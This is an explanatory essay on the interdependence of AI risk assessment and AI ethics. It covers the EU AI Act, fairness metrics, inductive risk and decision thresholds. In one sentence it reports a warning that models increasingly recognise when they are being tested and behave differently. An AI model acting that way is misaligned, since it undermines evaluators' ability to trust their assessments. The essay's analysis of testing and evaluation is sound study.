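# How AI risk and AI ethics depend on each other when the effects on society are unknown

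## What do "risk", "high-risk AI" and "disruptive" mean?

Assessing AI risk means working out what could go wrong when people build or use an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and how likely and how bad each outcome would be. AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build, sell and use such systems, and whether they should build some of them at all. Each depends on the other. People who call a system too risky have already judged which outcomes are harms and how much harm is acceptable. Judging that it would be wrong to release the system, in turn, relies on some estimate of what it will do. This dependence matters most when nobody can yet predict AI's effects on society well, because ethical judgments based on incomplete estimates are incomplete too.

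A company that has trained a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks (write text, answer medical questions, produce computer code), must decide whether to release it to the public. The decision raises a factual question, what will happen if the company releases the model, and a moral question, whether it may let that happen. The company has to work on both together because each depends on the other. What its testers look for depends on what they count as harm, and a team that counts only deaths and financial losses won't measure whether the model makes lonely users lonelier. The answer to the moral question depends in turn on how many people the release would hurt, who they are and what everyone else would gain.

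We can learn little about how risky or disruptive a model will be from technical facts alone. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. It was not a major technical advance, since OpenAI had taken an existing model and trained it further for conversation. But it was free and had a simple interface, and it gained a million users in five days. An assessor who looked only at how the model had changed would have missed the free access and simple interface, which mattered more.

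### Five senses of "risk"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) separates five uses of the word that are common across disciplines. With AI examples in place of the original medical ones, they are:

- an unwanted event that may or may not happen ("mass unemployment is a risk of AI")
- the cause of such an event ("that unmonitored chatbot is a risk")
- the probability of the event ("the risk that the filter misses an attack is 2%")
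- the statistical expectation value of the event, which is its probability multiplied by some measure of its severity
- the fact that someone decides with known probabilities, which decision theorists call a decision "under risk"

The fourth sense entered risk analysis through a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. It is now the standard technical meaning in many fields, and some analysts consider it the only correct one, but it has hardly affected ordinary speech. So a company's safety engineer and a worried member of the public can mean different things when they talk about the "risk" of the same model. The plain sense, a possible unwanted outcome, is the useful default, and the fourth sense is one common way to measure it.

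Suppose 2 million people put medical questions to the new model, and each of them has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of ending up in hospital after following bad advice. The risk in the fourth sense is 2,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 20 hospital admissions a year. Now suppose the advice is normally harmless, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a faulty update sends 200,000 people to hospital at once. The risk is again 20 admissions a year. Many people would much rather avoid the second situation, because they care about something the formula leaves out.

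Averages can also hide how often things go badly. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with hiring. Under a common legal benchmark, a selection process is unfair if it picks any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-picked group. In the paper's example, the expected figure is 85%, which passes, but more variation around that average raises the chance of falling below 80% by over 60%. (If the average is already below the line, at 75%, more variation lowers that chance.) Yet when Wilson and colleagues reviewed published fairness evaluations of hiring tools, they found that 75% of the time the evaluators had reported results with no estimate of variability.

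### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists say a decision is made under risk when the relevant probabilities are available, and under uncertainty when they are unavailable or only partly available. Suppose a hospital uses a skin-cancer classifier on the same kinds of patients, with the same cameras, as in thousands of earlier cases with confirmed diagnoses. The hospital can treat the rate of missed cancers as known, so its decision is about as close to pure risk as decisions about AI get.

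Wilson and colleagues illustrate uncertainty with an evaluator who can't honestly say that a model has a 40% chance of producing inaccurate information, only that the chance is between 25% and 50%. The evaluator thinks an error is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin flips and at most as likely as getting one head in one flip. Expected harm calculated from such a range is also a range. If each user's yearly chance of a hospital stay is between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000, the expected number of admissions among the 2 million users is between 2 and 200 a year, and a decision that looks easy if 2 are expected may look reckless if 200 are.

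Ignorance is the worst case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a use of the term for decisions with no probabilistic information at all, but for AI it is more useful to reserve it for cases where some of the possible outcomes have not occurred to anyone. Such outcomes can only be identified in hindsight. For example, a developer might prepare for wrong answers and offensive text without ever thinking that users could get the model to write malicious software. Zanotti and colleagues point out that language models in use have shown abilities nobody could foresee during training, and that other people adapt them to tasks the original designers never considered. Leaving an outcome out of an expected-value calculation has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Unforeseen benefits are left out too, but nothing guarantees that they cancel out the unforeseen harms.

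Real decisions don't always fit neatly into one of these categories. Strictly speaking, only textbook dice and coins have fully known probabilities, so analysts who treat a real decision as one under risk are simplifying it. This is often sensible for a component with a long service record, but much less so for a new kind of component whose failure rate experts have guessed. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that certain AI technologies pose deep uncertainties more than risks, because nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of a bad outcome. This fits the public release of a general-purpose model far better than it fits the skin-cancer classifier. The developer of a single model can even be in all three positions at once, with measured error rates on routine questions, rough guesses about misuse, and no idea about some of the longer-run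 consequences.

Being unsure whether something is dangerous is different from being in danger. A person who can't tell whether a grass snake is poisonous runs no risk of poisoning, because grass snakes have no poison. An untested AI system may likewise turn out to be harmless. The lack of tests is a reason to find out more, and perhaps to wait, but it is not evidence of harm.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

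When probability estimates are poor, it can help to ask where a risk comes from. Zanotti and colleagues borrow a method from the study of natural disasters that splits risk into three components. The hazard is the source of potential harm, including its size and often its likelihood. Exposure covers the people or things it could reach. Vulnerability is how susceptible they are to harm. With a volcano, the eruption is the hazard, the number of people and buildings nearby is the exposure, and a lack of shelters or evacuation plans creates vulnerability. There is no risk unless all three are present. Zanotti and colleagues use the split to analyse risk further, while keeping the usual definition in terms of probability and severity.

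The risk from an AI system may come mainly from the hazard, the exposure or the vulnerability of the people affected. A cancer classifier carries a serious hazard because a wrong diagnosis can kill. A recommender system, which picks the videos or products a person sees online, rarely does severe harm to any one person, but it reaches almost every user of the largest platforms, so modest concerns about privacy, addiction and manipulation apply on a massive scale. Social robots that keep older people company or help to teach autistic children have small hazards and few users, and the concern is mainly how vulnerable those users are. These components also interact. A shopping recommender that exploits its users' weaknesses, for example, combines high exposure with vulnerability. Exposure can also extend well beyond a system's users, as with the greenhouse gases from the energy that AI consumes.

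The split is useful because people can change each component. Governments reduced a hazard by banning asbestos, engineers reduce exposure by closing a cracked bridge, and antivirus software makes a computer's owner less vulnerable. The company with the new model could block it from giving diagnoses, start with a small group of users, or keep it away from children. People can take such steps without knowing a precise probability, but they have to decide whose vulnerability deserves attention first, and they can't settle that by studying the model.

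### "High-risk" in ordinary speech and in EU law

In ordinary speech, "high-risk" describes things dangerous enough to need more than the usual care, with no agreed cut-off. In the European Union, it is a legal category with a list attached. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. This is close to the product formula, although "combination" doesn't specify how to combine the two. The article doesn't define "harm". Its closest definition is of a "serious incident", which covers deaths and serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. It isn't obvious how to measure a breach of rights and a power cut on the same scale of severity.

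EU legislators sorted uses of AI into four tiers. Two official web pages, the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* and the European Commission's *AI Act*, illustrate the tiers as follows.

| Tier | Legal consequence | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable risk | Ban (nine practices) | Social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, "nudification" apps |
| High risk | Strict duties, including testing and human supervision | CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery |
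| Limited risk | Duty to inform users | Chatbots, systems that generate content |
| Minimal or no risk | None under the Act | Spam filters, video games |

*High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers AI in products, such as medical devices, machinery or toys, that EU product safety law already requires to pass an outside check before sale. The second covers uses listed in the EU AI Act's *Annex III*, which spans eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The entries are narrower than the names of the areas suggest. For example, the list includes software that scores a person's creditworthiness but exempts software that detects financial fraud, and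 it includes systems meant to sway how people vote but not tools that only help a party with campaign logistics.

The law classifies a system as high-risk based on the kind of purpose it is meant for (the duties for Annex III uses apply only from December 2027). Nobody has to multiply a probability by a severity for each new product, which makes the rules easier to predict. But the legal label may not match the actual danger. Zanotti and colleagues cite a complaint by Prainsack and Forgó that software classed as a medical device counts as high-risk whatever people use it for, while a smartwatch that may pose similar risks can avoid that label because it is treated as a lifestyle gadget.

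A list of uses works badly for a model that has no particular use, so EU legislators treated general-purpose models separately. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research note, explains that the law regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The strictest rules for such models apply to those with "systemic risk". The EU AI Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely as other firms build on the models.

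Regulators can't observe such effects before release, so they start with the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the initial threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 111*, a model that reaches the threshold is only presumed to carry systemic risk, and regulators should add tests of what models can do and adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Computing power is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for effects on society, so the threshold is a rather indirect measure of what people are worried about. If the company's new model is among the most advanced, it would probably fall under these rules. A second firm that turned the model into a CV sorter would also be supplying a high-risk system.

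### What makes a technology socially disruptive

Many new technologies, such as a better spam filter, save a little time and disrupt nothing. A cheap translation service might drive established agencies out of business, which is disruption in the commercial sense, but people would still know what a translation is, who is responsible for a bad one and what counts as a fair contract. Hopster and Maas (2023), in *The technology triad*, distinguish this market disruption, which stays within one domain, from social disruption. They define a technology as socially disruptive if it has the potential to affect "important pillars of human life and society" and thereby to reopen lasting questions of ethics and politics. They also use "transformation" to emphasise the size of a change, and "disruption" to emphasise that people lose their orientation, in some cases because the standards by which they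 would judge the technology have become doubtful.

Hopster and Maas regard AI as a paradigm case of a socially disruptive technology. They argue that even if AI made no further progress, the spread of existing techniques would bring about extensive social change. They cite the researcher Allan Dafoe's suggestion that AI belongs with information technologies such as writing and the printing press, or with older ways of making collective decisions, such as markets and bureaucracy. The comparison conveys the scale of change they have in mind, but it is little evidence that AI will reach that scale. The definition also depends on a technology's potential, so anyone who calls a technology socially disruptive in advance is both forecasting its effects and judging which parts of social life are important.

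High-risk AI and socially disruptive AI overlap much less than one might expect. An AI component in a surgical robot is high-risk, and its failure could kill someone, but it will probably change little about hospitals, patients or negligence law. An ordinary chatbot is in the EU scheme's limited-risk tier, yet hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots every day could change how children learn, how offices hire and whom people turn to when they are unhappy.

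"Societal impact" is the usual name for effects of this second kind, both good and bad. In work, it covers who has a job and how closely software supervises workers. In politics, it covers attempts to influence voters and shifts of power within and between countries. It also covers changes in relationships, for instance when a robot takes over part of the care of an elderly parent, and changes in knowledge. Hopster and Maas mention the argument that information technologies are changing what people mean by truth and trust. Finally, the term covers effects on institutions that sort people and settle disputes, such as schools, welfare offices and courts.

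Adding up the effects on individual users doesn't capture all of this. A reader who believes one fabricated news story is misled about one event. But if fabricated stories become so common that readers stop believing true ones, honest newspapers lose their audience and corrupt ministers become harder to expose, which also affects people who have never used an AI model.

### Three moral outlooks

Even the best forecast of such effects isn't enough to decide whether the company may release its model, and moral philosophers disagree about how to decide. Consequentialists judge an act by its outcomes. Since nobody knows these beforehand, they usually use the act's expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On this view, the company should release the model if doing so has a higher expected value than every alternative, including a delay.

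On a rights-based view, people have claims that others may not override merely to produce a larger total benefit. A company that exposes people to danger without their consent may therefore wrong them even if the expected benefits to others outweigh the expected harm.

Contractualists ask whether everyone affected does agree, or could reasonably agree, to the rules under which the company acts. Someone who would bear some of the danger and get nothing in return has a reason to refuse. To find out whether there are such people, the company needs to know how the harms and benefits are distributed, which a total such as the expected 20 hospital admissions does not show.

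## What moral judgements does a risk assessment contain?

The philosopher of science Heather Douglas argued that experts' estimates of risk involve value judgments. She made the argument in *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), a study of how scientists and regulators dealt with dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Regulators have traditionally had experts estimate how large a risk is before officials and interested parties negotiate over whether and how to reduce it. Douglas rejected the assumption that moral disagreement belongs only in the negotiation.

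The same is true of the company with the new general-purpose model. Its assessors have to decide which harms to look for, whose harms count, how to measure and add up those harms, and how much evidence is enough, and they can't decide any of this from test results alone.

### Which harms, and whose?

A risk assessment starts with a list of possible harms, and nobody tests for a harm that isn't on it. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) examines how the designers of benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models, make such lists. SuperGLUE, a popular benchmark of language understanding, combines eight language tasks. The designers of HELM, a newer benchmark, added a test of whether models can detect toxic language and openly presented their choice of tasks as a choice of values. No one can test a model on everything, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li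 argue that designers can't choose tasks without some view of which abilities are worth encouraging.

These choices have effects outside research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments rely partly on such tests to make highly consequential decisions about releasing models.

Assessors also decide whose harms to include. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI evaluation, reports the researcher Koch's argument that the pursuit of higher scores has led to privacy and copyright violations, emotional harm to underpaid data workers, and high energy use. An assessment that covered only the model's users would leave all of these out. The company could defend leaving them out, perhaps because another office deals with them, but it would have to give a moral reason.

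Legislators face the same choice on a larger scale. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses can be criticised for leaving out the media. They also point out that the law takes no account of how risks and benefits are distributed across society, or of chilling effects, where people avoid a service or keep quiet because they don't know who is watching them.

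Assessors also have to choose what to compare the model with. They often estimate marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as internet search. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends this comparison but warns that risk can rise step by step if developers compare each new model with the unsafe models already in circulation. Suppose a regulator accepts any model that is at most 5% more dangerous than the last one. After ten releases, the newest model could be 63% more dangerous than the starting point (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), even though each increase was small. A fixed baseline would reveal the total increase, but to choose one, the regulator has to decide which existing dangers people should have to accept.

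### Values need interpreting before anyone can measure them

An assessment under EU law has to cover fundamental rights as well as harms that are fairly easy to count, such as hospital admissions. Orwat and colleagues identify a problem with assessing rights that they call normative ambiguity, which arises when the people who assess and regulate risks differ over which values, concepts, priorities and boundaries are legitimate. Unlike ordinary uncertainty, normative ambiguity won't go away with more data, because two assessors can agree on everything the model will do and still disagree about whether it threatens privacy.

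On a narrow view, privacy means anonymity or secrecy. Computer scientists can measure this precisely. Differential privacy, for example, sets a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a person from the results of an analysis that included their data. German constitutional law recognises a broader right to "informational self-determination". On one reading, this right protects people's freedom to develop their own identity, and to speak and act without worrying about what others may infer from their data. Suppose a company trains a model on old chat logs, with a strong guarantee that nobody can recover any individual's messages. A customer then uses the model to infer from a stranger's casual posts that she is depressed. The company did well by the standard of differential privacy, but on the broader reading it helped cause a serious intrusion.

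Human dignity is harder still. Lawyers often explain it with the "object formula", which forbids treating a person as a mere object for achieving other people's goals. Orwat and colleagues find that nobody has yet turned this into criteria an assessor could apply. They describe a Finnish case in which a tribunal objected to the use of statistics about other people to judge one individual's creditworthiness. A lender could respond with a more accurate statistical model, which would reduce the number of wrong decisions, but it wouldn't answer the objection. (It is a further question whether someone can be wronged by a credit score that does them no harm.)

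The common good is the vaguest of the four values Orwat and colleagues discuss. It could mean shared institutions such as public health care, a fair distribution of the gains from AI, or the trust people need to take part in politics. An AI tool that lets insurers set a precise price for each customer would save healthy people money, but it might also undermine insurance as a way for the healthy to support the sick. Whether the tool is a risk or a benefit to the common good depends on what insurance is for.

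Normative ambiguity has limits, though. Orwat and colleagues acknowledge that courts have spent decades working out what fundamental rights require in particular situations, so an assessor can't interpret those rights however they like. But judges usually decide one case after the event, while an AI developer needs a general standard in advance.

### Fairness under two measures

Fairness, the remaining value, is where AI researchers have done the most measuring, and where it is easiest to see how much depends on the measure. Suppose an employer has 60 interview places and 200 applicants, 100 from group X and 100 from group Y. In group X 50 applicants are qualified, and in group Y 25 are. The employer is choosing between two CV-sorting tools:

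| | Tool A | Tool B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews for group X | 40, all qualified | 30, all qualified |
| Interviews for group Y | 20, all qualified | 30, of whom 25 are qualified |
| Share of all applicants interviewed (X, Y) | 40%, 20% | 30%, 30% |
| Share of qualified applicants interviewed (X, Y) | 80%, 80% | 60%, 100% |

Tool B is perfectly fair if fairness means that both groups have the same chance of an interview. Tool A fails the 80% benchmark by that measure, because it picks group Y at half the rate of group X. But if fairness means that qualified applicants have the same chance whichever group they belong to, tool A is perfectly fair and tool B isn't. Both measures are defensible. Someone who thinks group Y has fewer qualified applicants because its members went to worse schools has a reason to prefer tool B. A qualified applicant from group X who lost an interview to an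 unqualified one has a reason to object to tool B.

Even a better tool could not fully satisfy both measures without giving places to unqualified applicants or turning away qualified ones. Equal interview rates would give each group 30 of the 60 places. Group Y has only 25 qualified applicants, so at least five of its places would go to unqualified ones. If the tool also rejected enough qualified members of group Y to lower the share of them interviewed to 60%, even more places would go to unqualified applicants.

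After assessors agree on a measure, they still have to decide where unfairness begins. Wilson and colleagues re-analysed data from a test in which a language model ranked equally qualified CVs bearing names that suggested Black or white men. Among the 50 top-ranked candidates for each job, the outcome failed the 80% benchmark in about 55% of cases. They then tried a cut-off of about 67%, the point at which a gap among 50 candidates (20 against 30) becomes statistically significant. On the same data, the share of outcomes classed as discriminatory fell to about 21%. They stress that nobody has shown empirically that 80% captures unfairness better than 70% or 90% would.

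Their review of hiring studies also found that, of 21 fairness metrics, 20 describe how severe an unfairness is and only one is a valid probability.

All of these metrics presuppose that software should sort the applicants. Orwat and colleagues object that most fairness metrics concern groups, whereas a person can also reasonably want a decision based on her own situation, for example after an interview. An employer that compares tools A and B on fairness metrics alone may never consider rejecting both.

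### Adding up different harms

Most assessments end with an overall judgment, which requires weighting different harms against each other. Suppose the company can release its model in two versions. It expects the cautious version to lead to 10 hospital admissions a year and 4,000 leaks of private conversations, because the safety features store more data. It expects the plain version to lead to 20 admissions and 1,000 leaks. If one admission is as bad as 100 leaks, the plain version does harm equivalent to 30 admissions and the cautious version 50, so the plain version is better. If one admission is as bad as 1,000 leaks, the plain version's total is 21 and the cautious version's is 14, so the cautious version is better. The two versions are equally harmful if one admission is as bad as 300 leaks, and no experiment could show whether the correct number is higher or lower than that.

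Designers sometimes try to avoid choosing weights by treating everything equally, but equal weighting is also a choice. SuperGLUE's designers, for example, average the scores on all its tasks. HELM's designers instead report many measures side by side, which makes the trade-offs easier to see but leaves readers to combine the measures themselves. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept that a single number can be appropriate when someone needs a simple basis for a decision, but they deny that choosing to produce one is neutral.

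Orwat and colleagues are more worried about quantifying risk. They grant that numbers help regulators set limits, compare designs and monitor systems over time. But they warn that people tend to ignore whatever nobody has quantified, and that a score can make a political decision look like a scientific finding. They also argue that some rights should not be quantified at all, because accepting that a certain percentage of people will have their fundamental rights put at risk denies those people equal moral worth.

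Taken literally, this last argument means that no rate of error is acceptable. That would also rule out courts, which convict some innocent people, and human recruiters, who discriminate against some applicants. A weaker and more plausible claim is that some rights limit what anyone may sacrifice for efficiency, and that an assessor who lists violations of those rights as one harm among many has misdescribed them. Orwat and colleagues accept that most rights can be weighed against each other under strict conditions, so somebody still has to decide which rights are the exceptions.

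### How much evidence is enough?

So far the value judgments have been about what to measure. A well-known argument in the philosophy of science extends them to the evidence itself. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, was unimpressed by the usual reasons for thinking that science involves values, such as that scientists choose their topics and have personal biases. Opponents could reply that choosing a topic comes before the science starts, and that biases are lapses from it. Rudner wanted to find value judgments within scientific reasoning. The argument goes as follows:

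1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be, morally, to be mistaken.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their work.

In Rudner's example, we would want much stronger evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now use Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

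The argument also applies to tests of AI models. Suppose the company's testers try 50 times to get dangerous instructions out of the model and fail every time. If the model produces them on 1% of such attempts, the testers would still see 50 refusals in a row about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). They would need roughly 300 attempts to reduce the chance of missing the problem to about 5%. Fifty attempts are probably enough for a fault that makes the model occasionally rude, but nowhere near enough for one that helps people make a poison, even though the statistics are identical.

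A risk assessment can err by finding a danger that doesn't exist (a false positive) or by missing one that does (a false negative). With a given test, reducing one kind of error increases the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists are usually more anxious to avoid false positives, since they don't want textbooks to fill up with effects that don't exist. That policy is sensible for textbooks, but if engineers suspect a serious defect in an aircraft engine, it is better to delay the flight and find nothing wrong than to take off with a faulty engine.

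### Values at earlier stages

Rudner focused on a scientist's decision to accept a hypothesis. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), extended the argument to earlier choices about which method to use and how to classify and interpret the data.

The central example is a cancer study that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats different doses of dioxin for two years and then examined slides of the rats' livers. Pathologists later re-examined the slides from the female rats, and by 1990 there were three evaluations of the same tissue with three different tumour counts. For the 1990 review, which the paper industry requested, seven pathologists used new standards meant to make classification clearer, but they still disagreed so much that they settled cases by majority vote.

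A pathologist who classes every borderline slide as harmless will produce few false alarms but will probably make dioxin look safer than it is. Classing them all as cancerous errs in the opposite direction. Regulators relied heavily on this study, so the pathologists could foresee that understating the risk would endanger public health and overstating it would cost industry money. Douglas concludes that they should have considered these consequences.

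The counts then needed interpreting. The rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in tumours, which might mean that small doses are safe or that the study was too small to show the harm. With 50 rats at each dose, it couldn't have detected a one-percentage-point increase, which would be 10,000 extra cancers in a population of a million. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't.

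AI testers also have to decide whether a borderline answer, such as a vague or half-correct set of instructions, counts as dangerous help. Someone then has to decide what the score implies. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score at best measures performance on one dataset and one task. Anyone who draws a wider conclusion needs further assumptions, and should state them and look for evidence for and against each.

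Tests for dangerous capabilities depend heavily on such assumptions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the researcher Righetti's point that a model that can't do the test tasks is probably safe in that respect, but a model that can do them isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions correctly and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon, so assessors who treat correct answers as proof of danger will get many false positives. Reassuring results can also mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models are increasingly likely to recognise when they are being tested and to behave differently. When the evidence doesn't show which assumption is right, assessors have to consider which mistake would be worse.

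### A break-even calculation

A numerical example makes the connection between values and evidence exact. Suppose the tests leave a 10% chance that the company's model has a dangerous capability. Suppose also that withholding a safe model causes a loss of 5 units, because people miss out on its benefits, that releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 units, and that the two correct decisions cause no loss.

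Write p for the probability that the model is dangerous, L for the loss from releasing a dangerous model and C for the loss from withholding a safe one. The expected loss from releasing is p × L, and the expected loss from withholding is (1 − p) × C. The company should withhold if

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, which here is 5/105, or about 4.8%. Since 10% is higher, the company should withhold the model (the expected losses are 10 from releasing it and 4.5 from withholding it).

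Suppose a second assessor accepts all the test results but puts the loss from releasing a dangerous model at 30. The break-even probability rises to 5/35, or about 14.3%. Since 10% is lower, the company should release the model (the expected loss is 3 from releasing it and 4.5 from withholding it). The two assessors agree about the evidence but reach opposite verdicts, perhaps only because one of them counts harm to people in other countries or gives more weight to deaths relative to lost convenience.

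Their values also affect how much more testing is worthwhile. A perfect test would remove the expected loss from whichever option currently looks better, so it is worth up to 4.5 units to the first assessor and 3 to the second. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends a similar but less formal comparison, in which assessors weigh what they would learn from a test against its burden, given the model's risks and the developer's size and resources. It also recommends considering how far the developer created its own constraints, so a large company that has left itself two weeks before a launch can't rely too heavily on lack of time as a reason for less testing.

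### Should assessors just report probabilities?

The calculation seems to separate facts from values. The 10% comes from the testers, the 100 or 30 comes from whoever makes the decision, and the testers never have to accept or reject anything. Jeffrey (1956) gave essentially this reply to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Jeffrey agreed that anyone who accepts hypotheses must make value judgments, and concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept them, and let other people act on those probabilities.

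Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The evidence that it is clean might be good enough to justify inoculating a pet monkey but not a child. If the scientist declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, the declaration will be wrong for either the doctor or the vet, whereas a probability is useful to both. This applies even more strongly to a general-purpose model, which thousands of firms may use for purposes with very different stakes. A chance of error that a game designer would accept could be intolerable in a hospital, so a single certificate of safety for all uses makes little sense.

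Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists should only assign probabilities. A scientist who determines that the probability of a hypothesis is p has accepted another hypothesis, namely that the probability is p. That hypothesis could also be mistaken, so the scientist must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. But he counted Rudner's objection among the weightiest difficulties for his view, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to it. (Another was that the view doesn't resemble science as we know it, since physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.) He insisted only that the difficulties couldn't make the rival view, that scientists accept hypotheses, defensible.

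Logically, neither side clearly wins the exchange. Jeffrey can say that having a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a claim about that degree. In practice, though, an assessor has to stop investigating and write down a figure. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Steele argues that these advisers have to make value judgments for deep-seated pragmatic reasons, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

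Douglas's dioxin case raises a more damaging problem for Jeffrey, because its value judgments come before anyone calculates a probability. Suppose the estimate for the company's model would be 4% if graders dismissed every borderline answer and 16% if they counted every one as dangerous. The company should release the model at 4% even if the possible loss is 100, and withhold it at 16% even if the loss is only 30. How the graders treated borderline answers would therefore determine the decision whatever values the managers held, and managers who saw only a final figure of 10% would not know that it had.

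Assessors can still follow a modified version of Jeffrey's advice by reporting the range from 4% to 16% and explaining which choice produces each end. Wilson and colleagues do something similar when they conclude that the chance of a discriminatory result in their hiring data lies between about 20% and 57%, depending mainly on the cut-off. Decision-makers learn much more from this than from a single number, although the assessors still choose which alternatives are reasonable enough to include.

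### Are value-laden assessments arbitrary?

A sceptic might say that if values enter at every step, a company can get any verdict it likes, and risk assessment is just politics expressed in numbers. The dioxin case partly supports this objection, because the review that the paper industry requested led to looser regulation in Maine.

Douglas answers that values may help determine how much evidence to demand, given the consequences of error, but may not serve as evidence themselves. A developer who reasons "we need this model to be safe, so it is safe" has made a mistake, however admirable the company's goals are. The 10% in the example is also an estimate about a matter of fact, because whether the model has the dangerous capability does not depend on anyone's values.

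The company can enforce the restriction by having graders work without knowing which model wrote the answers, so that their hopes don't influence their judgement. (This wasn't fully possible with the rats, because high doses caused visible liver damage.) The company can also set its standards before the results come in. Otherwise, a developer that wanted to ignore a danger could keep asking for stronger proof and claim that it was only being careful about false positives.

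Rudner argued that hiding value judgments doesn't make science more objective, because scientists still make them, only haphazardly. He thought objectivity requires scientists to be precise about which value judgments they are making and which others they could have made. If risk assessors do this, other people can change the values and see whether the verdict changes. In the break-even example, with a 10% chance of danger and a loss of 5 from withholding a safe model, the company should withhold the model whenever the loss from a dangerous release is above 45. People who put that loss at 60 and people who put it at 6,000 therefore agree on this decision, while those who put it at 30 and those who put it at 100 still need to settle whether it is above 45.

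This works less well when there are dozens of choices. Wilson and colleagues concede that describing every source of uncertainty is probably impossible, and the same must be true of value judgments, since assessors don't notice all the ones they make. For example, an assessor who has never thought of data workers as people the model affects won't list their exclusion as an assumption.

Stating a value openly does not make it a good one either. If the company announces that it counts only harms to paying customers, its assessment is transparent and easy to reproduce but still bad. The announcement does, however, show critics exactly what to object to. They can argue that other people's injuries matter just as much, and perhaps also that the company was never entitled to make that choice alone.

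## Is there more to the ethics of AI than its risks?

If risk assessments already contain so many moral judgments, a thorough one might seem to settle the ethics as well. The company would list everything that could go wrong with its model, state openly how it weighs each harm, and release the model if the result is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, in its 2026 revision, accepts that risk comes up in most ethical debates about AI but gives five reasons for not framing the whole subject in terms of it:

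- some ethical considerations are not about consequences
- how to evaluate consequences is itself an ethical question
- technical work on avoiding risks is not part of ethics
- some of AI's bad consequences are already real, so they are not risks
- ethics should offer a positive vision of the future, not only warnings

Some of the entry's reasons are better than others. The one about technical work doesn't really support the conclusion that ethics is about more than risk. Supporting it would take an ethical question that isn't about risk, but technical work is offered as work on risk that isn't ethics. It's also doubtful that such work is free of ethics in practice. Suppose an engineer can set a filter to stop 99% of requests for help with poisons and refuse 10% of ordinary chemistry homework, or to stop 95% and refuse only 1%. Building the filter is engineering, but choosing the setting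 means deciding how much inconvenience to pupils the extra safety is worth.

A risk analyst can also agree that evaluating consequences is an ethical matter, as it was when the company had to weigh leaked conversations against hospital admissions. But this doesn't show that ethics involves anything more than evaluating consequences.

Harms that have already happened are a better example. Suppose the company paid the people who labelled its training data too little to live on. What it now owes them, perhaps back pay or an apology, doesn't depend on what the model will do after release. One could treat the underpayment mathematically as a risk with a probability of 100%, but that wouldn't help decide what the company owes.

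The call for a positive vision is also justified. Someone who looks only at risks can always reduce them by advising a company to build nothing, and can't choose between two equally safe products. If one AI tutor drills pupils for exams and another gets them to argue about what they have read, the company needs some idea of a good education to decide which is more worth building.

### Harming and wronging

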